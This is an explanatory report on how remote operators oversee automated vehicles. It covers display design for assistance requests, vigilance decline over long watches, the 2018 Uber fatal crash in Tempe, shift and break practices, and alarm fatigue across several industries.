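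Fog cut visibility to 25 metres in half of the conditions. A car at 40 km/h covers that distance in just over two seconds, so participants who relied on video alone could hardly see a car before it arrived. In half of the conditions, the display used sensor data to draw boxes around other road users.

| Measure | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision score, in fog | 0.41 | 0.11 |
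| Distance to the nearest oncoming car, in fog | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| Mental demand, in fog (1 to 21) | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Decision time, all weather | 23.5 s | 28.3 s |

The collision score went as high as 1.5, so it does not translate directly into a percentage of turns, but the boxes lowered it to the average for clear weather. *Improving road user perception in adverse weather* (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier DLR experiment with 34 participants, which also found fewer collisions when the screen showed boxes, especially in fog.

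The simulated shuttle turned when participants told it to, even into traffic. The collisions therefore measure people's judgement rather than the safety of a real service, whose vehicles should not drive into an oncoming car even if told to. In the experiment, no box was missing or around the wrong thing, but in thick fog an operator has no way to spot a road user that the sensors have missed.

The shuttle needed help because it had no signal from the traffic light, not because its sensors had failed, so it was reasonable to assume accurate boxes here. Many real requests have other causes. When a vehicle stops because it cannot identify an object, the operator has to judge the vehicle's classification of that object, and displaying the classification may bias that judgement.

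Suppose that the ADS mislabels an object in 50 of every 1,000 requests. If agents who see only the video notice 90% of these errors, they miss five. If also seeing a confident label lowers the detection rate to 50%, they miss 25. The agents look just as busy but add much less protection. A designer could reduce this risk by hiding the label until the agent has answered, which would add some delay, or by marking uncertain classifications differently from confident ones.

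Boxes also do little to explain why a vehicle has stopped. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, showed 114 people online videos of seven situations in which an automated vehicle had come to a stop. Each group saw the vehicles and pedestrians with boxes around them, solid colouring, both or neither. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they thought they understood the system, how aware they felt or how much they trusted it. Complacency differed slightly overall, but not clearly between any two groups.

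This evidence is limited, because watching clips from a single front camera is very different from an operator's job, but it is compatible with the fog results. Boxes help people find road users who are hard to see. Understanding why a vehicle has stopped is a different task, and a line of text such as "Stopped: cannot tell whether the truck ahead is parked" might help more with that than adding more boxes.

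Shi and colleagues note that software at the operator's workplace may alter sensor data before displaying it, so even video without boxes is not always a direct view. The 2026 fog experiment also compared a driver's view with one from above and behind the shuttle and one from directly overhead. Real vehicles have no cameras overhead, so the last two views have to come from roadside cameras or a three-dimensional reconstruction based on sensor data. Any object the sensors miss may also be missing from the reconstruction.

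In fog, all three views had a collision score of 0.12 with boxes and scores ranging from 0.23 to 0.65 without them. The paper is inconsistent about which view was worst without boxes. In the results, it is the view from behind, but the practical advice is to avoid the overhead view. The list of camera settings also places the "third-person" camera 30 metres up, pointing straight down. A camera at that height would barely see the road through fog with 25 metres of visibility, so the worst score may belong to the overhead view.

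### More information or a faster answer?

Extra information on the screen can slow operators down. The boxes in the fog experiment added almost five seconds to the average decision, perhaps because participants made sure they had checked every road user, or because the boxes took effort to process. Schrank and colleagues favour the first explanation, since collisions fell. They advise against setting time limits for remote assistants or giving them time-critical tasks. Their own left-turn task, in which the operator chooses when to go, is an example of such a task.

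Scoring agents on handling time, as Waymo does, could lead them to skip parts of the display. A prominent clock could have a similar effect. One solution would be to show the waiting time only to the supervisor who allocates staff.

The operator also doesn't have to do every task the display allows. Schrank and colleagues (2024) recommend that someone else talk to passengers while the operator deals with the driving problem, because a second task lowered operators' awareness even in simple, familiar situations. The operator still needs to know if a passenger is opening a door, but a symbol is enough for that.

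Schrank (2026), in *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface*, suggests that the interface could also adapt to the context or to the operator's state. For example, a request about a blocked lane might bring up the rear cameras, while a request about a dirty seat would bring up only the cabin. The pilots who disliked the automatic zoom are a reason for caution. A display that rearranges itself can remove something the operator was using, so adding a panel is safer than moving or replacing one.

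### How the question shapes the answer

A yes-or-no prompt is quick to answer, as the DLR times show, and easy for software to use. But it works only if it contains the right question. *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, a poster from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes drawing a path as a more flexible form of input. That flexibility is useful when the vehicle's software has misinterpreted the scene, because the operator can draw a path the software didn't propose.

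The wording of a prompt can build in an assumption. "Pass the parked truck?" presupposes that the truck is parked and can lead the agent to look for oncoming traffic. "Is the truck parked or waiting in traffic?" directs the agent's attention to the truck. The Austin prompt had a different flaw because it combined two questions.

The screen also needs a "Cannot tell" button that keeps the vehicle stopped and brings up another view or another person. An agent with only "Yes" and "No" has to guess when the picture is too poor to judge. Labelling the buttons with their consequences, such as "Stay stopped" and "Pass when clear", would also let the agent catch a misunderstanding before the answer reaches the vehicle.

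These recommendations are based more on reasoning than on measurement. None of the experiments above varied the wording of a prompt or tested how often people accept a suggested action that is wrong. Researchers could easily add the second test to the DLR set-up by making the "Give Clearance" suggestion wrong in a few trials and counting how many participants follow it.

### A truck in the way

A robotaxi has stopped behind a double-parked delivery truck on a street with one lane in each direction. The car would have to cross the centre line to pass.

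On a screen that shows enough for the agent to decide, the request reads "Stopped 40 seconds: is the truck ahead parked or waiting in traffic?" Live video from the front and sides shows the truck's hazard lights flashing, and a label shows that the picture is 0.4 seconds old. A replay of the past minute shows the driver climbing out with a parcel. The map shows that the next junction is 200 metres away, so a queue is unlikely to reach this far back. A line marks the car's proposed path around the truck, and shading marks the part of the road that the truck hides from the sensors. The screen also shows that the car has one passenger, who is wearing a seat belt. The agent can choose "Parked: pass when the lane is clear", "Waiting: stay behind", "Draw another path" or "Cannot tell".

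The agent chooses "Parked", and the car then waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and decides when to go. Leaving the timing to the car matters because people are slow at such tasks. The DLR participants needed almost a minute to accept a similar request and set a path, and the oncoming traffic could have changed completely in that time.

A misleading screen for the same scene shows a single still image from the moment the car stopped. The truck is boxed and labeled "parked vehicle", and the prompt reads "Proceed around obstacle?" with a highlighted "Yes" button. The screen has no replay or map and doesn't show how old the image is. The agent clicks "Yes", and the car passes the truck safely.

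The screen appears to work and may do so for the next fifty trucks, but the truck after that is at the back of a queue for a red light. It has not moved for 40 seconds, so the ADS has labelled it as parked, and it hides the cars in front of it. The agent sees almost the same image, label and prompt as before and clicks "Yes" again. The car detects no oncoming traffic and crosses the centre line, but a row of stopped cars ahead of the truck leaves it no space to pull back in. Its collision check did not prevent this because the path was clear as far as its sensors could detect.

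A replay would have shown the truck rolling to a stop behind other traffic. If the agent still wasn't sure, answering "Cannot tell" could prompt the car to edge left within its lane so its cameras could see past the truck.

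## How well can people keep watch over automation that rarely fails?

People who monitor automated vehicles watch hours of uneventful driving, and their oversight can fail in three ways. They detect fewer rare signals as a shift goes on, they check a system less once it has been right for a long time, and they need time to work out what has been happening when something goes wrong. These failures have different causes, so a measure that prevents one may not prevent another.

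### The clock test

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing targets. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for them. His participants watched a 6-inch pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported whenever it made a double step. The task was easy, but their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

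Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, observers detected about 85% of the signals at first and about 75% by the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A 1958 experiment by Jenkins found that much shorter breaks can also help. People watched for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without pauses, they missed more and more double steps and responded to the flashes more slowly. A 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

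The decline also depends on how much there is to watch. In the late 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 48 men monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours, with 4, 8 or 16 targets on it. Ten times every half hour, the symbols beside a target changed. Men with 16 targets took longer to notice the changes, and their performance declined over the session, while those with 4 or 8 showed no decline. An FAA follow-up with 26 men and 26 women again found that detection slowed with 16 targets, with no clear difference between the sexes.

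A map of a robotaxi fleet has far more than 16 moving symbols, so these results are discouraging for fleet monitoring. But even the slowest of these experiments presented a signal every few minutes. Someone watching a mature automated vehicle might wait months for a serious error, a wait that laboratories cannot easily reproduce.

### Why people miss more

Someone watching a vehicle's video will often see something slightly odd, such as late braking or a drift towards the lane line, and must decide whether to report it. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, separates the person's sensitivity (how well they can tell real faults from harmless oddities) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a fault). The person will report fewer real faults if their sensitivity drops, if they want more evidence, or if they look away or daydream.

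False reports help to tell these causes apart. In the illustrative figures below, observers rate how odd each event seems. Their ratings are assumed to follow one bell curve for harmless events and another for real faults, with means two standard deviations apart at the start.

| State of the observer | Real faults reported | Harmless events reported as faults |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% |
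| Wants stronger evidence | 69% | 7% |
| Finds faults harder to distinguish | 69% | 16% |
| Pays no attention 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people on watch become more cautious about reporting a signal or less sensitive to it. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that they became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. The dispute has lasted partly because observers in many experiments make almost no false reports. When the rate of false reports is already close to zero, it cannot fall much further, so growing caution looks like a loss of sensitivity. Researchers who reanalysed one large data set in 2022 found that lapses of attention better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that not all of them should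 be dismissed.

The right response for a control room depends on why operators miss faults. A camera that detects closed or wandering eyes can catch some lapses, but it will not help an operator who is watching the screen but has become reluctant to report anything. Operators become more reluctant when faults are rare. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays that contained a target from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people reported more of them correctly and also made more false reports.

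### The task that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers tend to create this problem. They see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. People are left with the tasks that engineers could not automate, and must also check the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone must still notice if an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

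Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. If the computer uses more information and works faster, the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The half-hour limit is too strict as a general rule. Observers in the experiments above got worse, but they still detected most signals, and the FAA's participants with 4 or 8 targets did not get worse over two hours. The argument about checking also applies less to driving than to the chemical plants Bainbridge had in mind. Most adults can recognise a car running a red light, whereas few could say what the pressure in a reactor should be at a given minute. People watching automated cars mainly lack time, because a bad decision may become visible only a second or two before a collision.

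Bainbridge's point about taking over has held up better. An operator running a process by hand keeps track of its current state, recent decisions and what is likely to happen next. Operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to develop this awareness. Someone who has only been monitoring the automation lacks it, and has to act quickly on very little information. Manual skills also fade without use. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice.

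A robotaxi's surroundings change too fast for half an hour of preparation to be useful, but a remote operator faces a smaller version of the same problem. The DLR participants who took most of a minute to set a path around a parked vehicle had never seen it before the request arrived.

### Trusting a system that has been right

Even a rested, alert person five minutes into a shift can neglect to check automation because it has always worked. Researchers call this automation complacency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), drawing on work by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, defines it as insufficient attention to an automated system and its output, typically because the system rarely fails. People are less likely to detect failures in systems that fail less often, so making automation more reliable can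 make people worse at monitoring it.

An operator's trust in the automation may be reasonable from their own point of view. If a vehicle makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, a person watching it full-time for 2,000 hours a year will see one about every five years, and nearly every check will be wasted effort. But a company with 1,000 such vehicles on the road will have one of these errors about every ten hours.

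A break can reverse the vigilance decrement, but there is little reason to expect it to cure over-trust, because the operator returns with the same experience of a car that has never gone wrong.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk.

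The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Its label for her alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path.

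Uber's system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the safety driver took over. After that second, even the hardest braking the system allowed could not have prevented the crash, and the design did not permit emergency braking just to lessen the impact. About 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated 20 ways the woman might have walked, its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17.

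Uber's design therefore relied on the safety driver. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She then looked up, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

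The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing supports that view over a vigilance decrement, in which attention fades during a long watch. She began streaming a show a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes into the drive. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, which gave her plenty of reason to trust the car. But the video can't show what she believed, and she might have watched the show out of boredom while knowing that the car could fail.

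The NTSB sharply criticized Uber's supervision. The company had cameras facing its safety drivers but seldom reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The checks were neither random nor regular, so those figures don't measure how common phone use was, but they gave Uber good reason to check more often. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's video before the crash.

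Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars about five months earlier. That person had noted events on a laptop while the driver watched the road. A simpler tablet let one person do both jobs, so Uber could put more cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining driver more to do and removed a safeguard, since a second person might have spotted the pedestrian or reminded the driver to look up.

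When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, down from the ten hours of driving it had previously allowed. A new camera system chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The time limits were sensible but would not have prevented this crash, because the driver had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes that evening. The camera system would probably have caught the 26.5-second glance, which came more than 20 minutes before the woman stepped into the road.

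### Measuring tired and overloaded operators

Remote staff sit in an office, where a company can measure their condition more easily than in a car. In a DLR study, *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance*, Walocha, Schrank and colleagues used eye tracking, skin conductance and heart activity to sort operators' workload into three classes. The method picked the right class 58% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time if the classes were equally common, so the signals contain some information about workload, but the method is not accurate enough for an employer to fairly send someone home based on its results.

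A DLR poster, *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, reports that heart rate and its variability changed with how often tasks arrived, while the number of skin conductance peaks and the speed of recovery changed with how complex the tasks were. The skin conductance result is potentially more useful to a control room, which can already count requests from its log but has no record of how difficult each one felt.

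These studies look for strain while people work on tasks, not boredom between tasks. Evidence from people in vehicles suggests that waiting can be tiring. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports that fatigue and underload were more pronounced with Level 3 automation in a test-track experiment that measured brain activity. A remote agent between requests is waiting for a signal, like the person in a Level 3 car, but without the car's motion or any personal danger.

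*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) used a wider set of measures, including blink duration, breathing and heart activity, in a simulator and on real trains. In both settings, it also timed drivers' reactions to visual targets beside the track. In the simulator, it counted missed responses to the dead man's handle, a control that drivers must keep operating to show that they are alert. A control centre could copy these response tests, because a slow or missed response is direct evidence of a problem, whereas a long blink has to be interpreted.

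There is less research on long, quiet shifts. Wang and colleagues, whose participants wore vibrating vests, say their results may not apply to slower monitoring or longer sessions.

### Shifts and breaks in 2026

The letters that companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026 give some details of working hours.

| Company | Working time | Breaks | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days at a time | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | Fatigue training and time off for fatigue |
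| May Mobility | 6 hours 55 minutes of active work in a working day of 8¼ hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | A questionnaire and a manager's assessment before each shift |
| Tesla | About 7.5 active hours, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Software to detect inattention |
| Waymo | Typically nine-hour shifts, including one overnight | Agents can log out when tired | A programme that assesses cognitive overload and mental health |

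May Mobility's schedule comes closest to what the vigilance experiments support, because it sets a maximum interval between breaks. If Tesla's operators spaced their three breaks evenly, they would work for almost two hours at a stretch. Both intervals would be long for someone watching a screen where little happens, but they are easier to defend for people who answer requests, because each request interrupts the monotony.

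Aurora's 12-hour shifts raise a separate concern, which is fatigue. Two-hour experiments cannot establish whether someone can make good decisions in the eleventh hour of a night shift, after several such nights. Short breaks restore attention but do not replace sleep. Interiano points to Aurora's fatigue training and says that staff can report fatigue without fear of retaliation. Longer shifts have the advantage of fewer handovers, with two shifts a day instead of three. But they are three times as long as Uber's four-hour limit, and the difference between answering requests and watching the road only partly explains that gap.

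Frequent rotation keeps watchers fresh, but at each handover the replacement has to learn what the outgoing person already knew about the situation. Waymo's example shifts overlap by an hour, which would allow an outgoing agent to explain an unresolved incident, though the company does not give this as the reason. Routine requests that last seconds leave little to hand over.

Several companies also depend on staff to admit that they are tired. May Mobility takes anyone who reports fatigue off active work and calls the measure non-disciplinary. Tesla says in its letter that operators need not continue if they report symptoms, but also that drowsy driving may lead to dismissal, which gives an operator who notices they were nodding off a reason to keep quiet. Waymo's log-out button lets agents avoid an awkward conversation with a manager, but they may hesitate to use it when the queue is long.

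### Checking that someone is paying attention

Monitoring software checks on staff without relying on them to report themselves. Tesla uses it for remote operators, and Uber used a camera in the same way for safety drivers. The NTSB judged that the camera and the second person began to address Uber's lack of oversight, but it had no measurements of how much they improved detection. A camera can show that someone's eyes are on the road or the screen, but not whether they have noticed anything, which was Bainbridge's objection to logs.

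Planted test events come closer to measuring that. A supervisor could insert a recorded scene of a car about to pass a school bus into an operator's work and see whether the operator objects. Because the supervisor knows the right answer, they can give the operator immediate feedback, which helped Mackworth's participants. The events also make faults more frequent, and Baddeley and Colquhoun's results suggest operators would then report more of them.

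The same results suggest that planted tests would also lead to more false reports, which become a problem if there are too many. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people made every decision themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work. Telling the operator straight after each test that it was a test should limit the loss of trust, since the vehicle's real record is unchanged. It would also be reckless to plant an event that distracts someone from a live vehicle, so tests belong in quiet periods.

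Zoox told Markey that it regularly tests its remote staff but did not specify whether the tests arrive unannounced among real requests. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events, so it already has material suitable for such tests. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without planted tests in a working robotaxi control centre, though a company could run one fairly cheaply.

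### Answering requests instead of watching

As a remedy, Waymo, Tesla and Aurora have chosen to stop asking remote staff to watch at all. An agent who receives a request knows there is something to look at. For example, the safety driver in the Tempe crash did not reliably watch the road during the drive, but she took control within three seconds when the car alerted her, about 19 minutes before the crash, that its automation was disengaging.

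When a pool of agents is shared across a fleet, more reliable vehicles also need not leave staff bored. If each car needs help half as often, the company can have each agent cover twice as many cars, and requests will arrive at the same rate. A person assigned to one car would have less to do.

The other two problems remain, however. An agent at May Mobility who has approved hundreds of sound proposals may approve the next one without much thought. Every request also comes from a car the agent has not been following, so the agent has to understand the scene from scratch. Request-only work relieves agents of watching, which is worth the slow start as long as the vehicle can wait.

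It also means that nobody notices when a vehicle is making a mistake that its own software has not detected. Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It would not have sent a request before then, and by that point no remote agent could have answered in time. The Waymo cars that drove past loading school buses in autumn 2025 did so without human input.

Having people watch the video again would recover only part of this. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty and more than 3,000 vehicles, so it could have watched little more than 2% of its fleet at once, even if its staff had done nothing else. Watching the whole fleet would take roughly one person per moving car, and each would have the job that the Tempe driver did badly, but with delayed video and no brake pedal. Watching would be more useful for slower mistakes, such as a car that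 keeps circling a block or stands in a fire lane without reporting a fault.

Software can independently check for some mistakes, for example by flagging every car that moves while a nearby bus has its stop arm out. Bainbridge called for this kind of alarm and also identified its weakness. If the software shares the car's cameras or its method of recognising buses, both may fail together, and the absence of an alarm will look like a sign that the car is driving well.

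Companies can also review recordings afterwards. Waymo provided about 400,000 paid trips a week in February. If one trip in 10,000 contained a serious undetected error, there would be 40 a week. Reviewers who watched a random 1% of trips, at 15 minutes each, would watch 1,000 hours of video a week. Even if they noticed every such error, they would find one only about every two and a half weeks. The work would be as tedious as other monitoring, but reviewers could pause the video, take a break every half hour and be tested with planted errors without endangering anyone. Reviewing every encounter with a school bus would be far more efficient than a random sample, but someone would first have to think of looking for that mistake.

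## When do operators stop heeding alerts?

Staff who do not continuously watch vehicles learn of most trouble from alerts, which might report a collision, an open door or a passenger who does not answer. When many alerts in a row turn out to need no action, staff can develop alert fatigue: they respond more slowly, look less carefully or stop responding. Alert fatigue comes from too many alerts, unlike the vigilance decrement, which sets in when signals are rare.

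### False, needless or simply too many

A false alert reports something that did not happen, such as a collision when the car has only hit a pothole. Engineers call an alert a nuisance alert if it is true but requires no action, such as a report that a car has stood still for three minutes when it is waiting for a train to pass. Better sensors would prevent the false collision report, but preventing the nuisance alert requires a better rule for when to alert the operator.

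*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, describes nuisance alerts that continue after a controller has fixed the problem, because the software has not recognised the fix. A "stopped vehicle" alert that sounds every minute while a tow truck is on its way would be the same kind of failure.

Even true and useful alerts can arrive faster than people can handle them. Hiring more staff solves that problem, but if the alerts are false, it only divides the tedious work of handling them among more people.

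The number of false alerts operators get depends partly on where designers set the alarm thresholds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Each low threshold is easy to defend because a missed crash is hard to justify, but the resulting false alerts add up across a fleet.

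### Two emergencies a day

The figures in this example are invented. A fleet drives 10,000 vehicle-hours a day and has two real emergencies. A detector catches 99% of emergencies and raises one false alert per 100 vehicle-hours. It therefore produces 1.98 real alerts and 100 false ones a day, and the share that are real is:

1.98 ÷ (1.98 + 100) ≈ 1.9%

| Change to the example | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share that are real | Missed emergencies |
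|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 100 | 1.9% | One in 50 days |
| The detector catches every emergency | 2 | 100 | 2.0% | None |
| One false alert per 5,000 vehicle-hours | 1.98 | 2 | 50% | One in 50 days |
| A second check removes 98% of false alerts and 5% of real ones | 1.88 | 2 | 48% | One in 8 days |
| The fleet has a tenth as many emergencies | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2% | One in 500 days |

Catching the last 1% of emergencies barely changes the chance that an alert is real. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts must become fifty times rarer. A second check, such as looking for damage on camera after a sensor registers a jolt, could achieve that, but in this example it makes missed emergencies six times as common. The company could prevent most of the additional misses by moving doubtful alerts to a slower queue instead of discarding them.

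The last row shows a problem for a company whose vehicles are improving. If emergencies become rarer and the detector stays the same, its alerts become less believable.

### What false alarms and misses do to people

Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance is the willingness to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the willingness to continue other work when none does. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and missed events to reduce only reliance.

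Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while checking whether a deliberately hard-to-read gauge had left its safe range. Such failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no help with the gauge, while others had a spoken alert that was perfect, gave 32 false alarms or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

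| Alert system | Average time to report a failure | Average time after a true alert | Sensitivity to failures (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose system missed failures watched the gauge themselves, but still acted at once when an alert sounded. Students whose system gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect system, and did worse than students with no alerts at all. They also tracked the target less accurately while the system was silent, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge, even though silence always meant that nothing was wrong.

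Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and so lower people's trust in the whole system. In a control centre, an operator who gets many false collision alerts might be slow to open the alert for a real crash and might waste time checking cars that have reported nothing. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found a similar asymmetry. The false alarm rate affected trust in both alerts and silence, while how often silence was correct had little effect on how people responded to alerts.

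These results do not show that a fleet's alert system should allow more misses to reduce false alarms. The students lost a few points when a failure was missed, whereas a passenger may die if an emergency is missed. The groups had only about eight people each, and even in the false-alarm group 56% of the alerts were true, far more than the 2% in the fleet example.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people handled alerts alongside another task. As the share of true alerts rose, people more often followed them without checking, and this became more common than checking when about 70% of alerts were true. When there was no alert, people relied on the silence more often than they checked once silence was right about 60% of the time. Both figures are rough, because only three of the studies measured checking after alerts and only two measured it during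 silence.

Checking is usually what a company wants from a remote operator, who can open the vehicle's video before doing anything else. The danger is that the operator neither acts nor checks. Schuler sets out a rule, proposed by the researcher Jessie Yang, for when a check is worth more than ignoring the alert:

share of alerts that are real > cost of checking ÷ (benefit of catching an emergency + cost of missing one)

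Suppose that a check takes a minute and the company values the benefit and cost on the right at only 1,000 minutes of staff time. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.1% of alerts are real, so operators should check every alert in the fleet example. Checking all 102 would take less than two hours a day. But if ten operators share them, each sees about ten alerts a day and a real one about every five days. An operator with that experience might conclude that alerts mean nothing, even though ignoring them would be a serious mistake.

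Claims that a detector is "99% accurate" can also mislead companies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 studies and estimated that automated aids start to improve people's performance when they are right about 65% of the time, with a plausible range of 39% to 72%. They could not find a similar cut-off for the share of alerts that are true. When they applied the 65% figure to software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, the software passed if they counted all the times it correctly gave no alert, but failed if they left those out. The invented fleet detector's accuracy also depends on what is counted. It is right 99% of the time if each vehicle-hour counts as one decision, yet 98% of its alerts are false.

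### Controllers who kept responding

The "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to neglect true ones, is weaker in some real workplaces than in the laboratory. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from five US facilities, each warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often acted before the alert.

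Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found the same early action in a larger sample. Controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts at centres that handle cruising aircraft, or to 44% at facilities nearer airports. None of these cases ended in an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, so a lack of response often meant that the controller already knew about the situation.

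This is only partly reassuring for vehicle fleets. Controllers follow their aircraft continuously and can judge an alert against what they already know, which remote agents usually cannot do. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest cry-wolf effect. In addition, the FAA commissioned the 2007 research after incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

Evidence from drivers is mixed too. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether they were mostly right or often wrong, which suggests that people do not automatically pay more attention to a more accurate system.

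### Plants, hospitals and a fishing boat

Industrial control rooms have the clearest targets for alarm rates. The main references are Publication 191 from EEMUA, a UK-based association of industrial equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their figures together. An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and performance counts as poor above about two. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The EEMUA figures come from the third edition of Publication 191, which EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has replaced.

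Actual plants were far from these targets when the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared them.

| Measure | EEMUA's recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

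An operator who receives 350 alarms in ten minutes has less than two seconds for each. A high-priority label is also of little use when a third of all alarms carry it.

Engineers usually start by finding and fixing the "bad actors", the few alarms that sound often and unnecessarily. A sensor hovering around its limit can set off the same alarm hundreds of times, which engineers can stop by adding a short delay or a wider margin. In a student project at one industrial site, Snelgar identified fixes to the worst alarms that were projected to cut the alarm rate by 40%. After such a cut, an average oil and gas plant would still have 720 alarms a day, five times the recommended number. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's targets may require a tenfold reduction. A reduction that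 large requires engineers to go through the full list and justify each alarm.

When alarms don't improve, staff may stop responding to them, as has happened in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Nurses and doctors sometimes ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient's decline, and in some cases staff deliberately disabled alarms.

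Disabling an alarm can be fatal. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes how three fishermen drowned off Scotland in April 2016 after their boat flooded. The crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

### Which targets suit a fleet?

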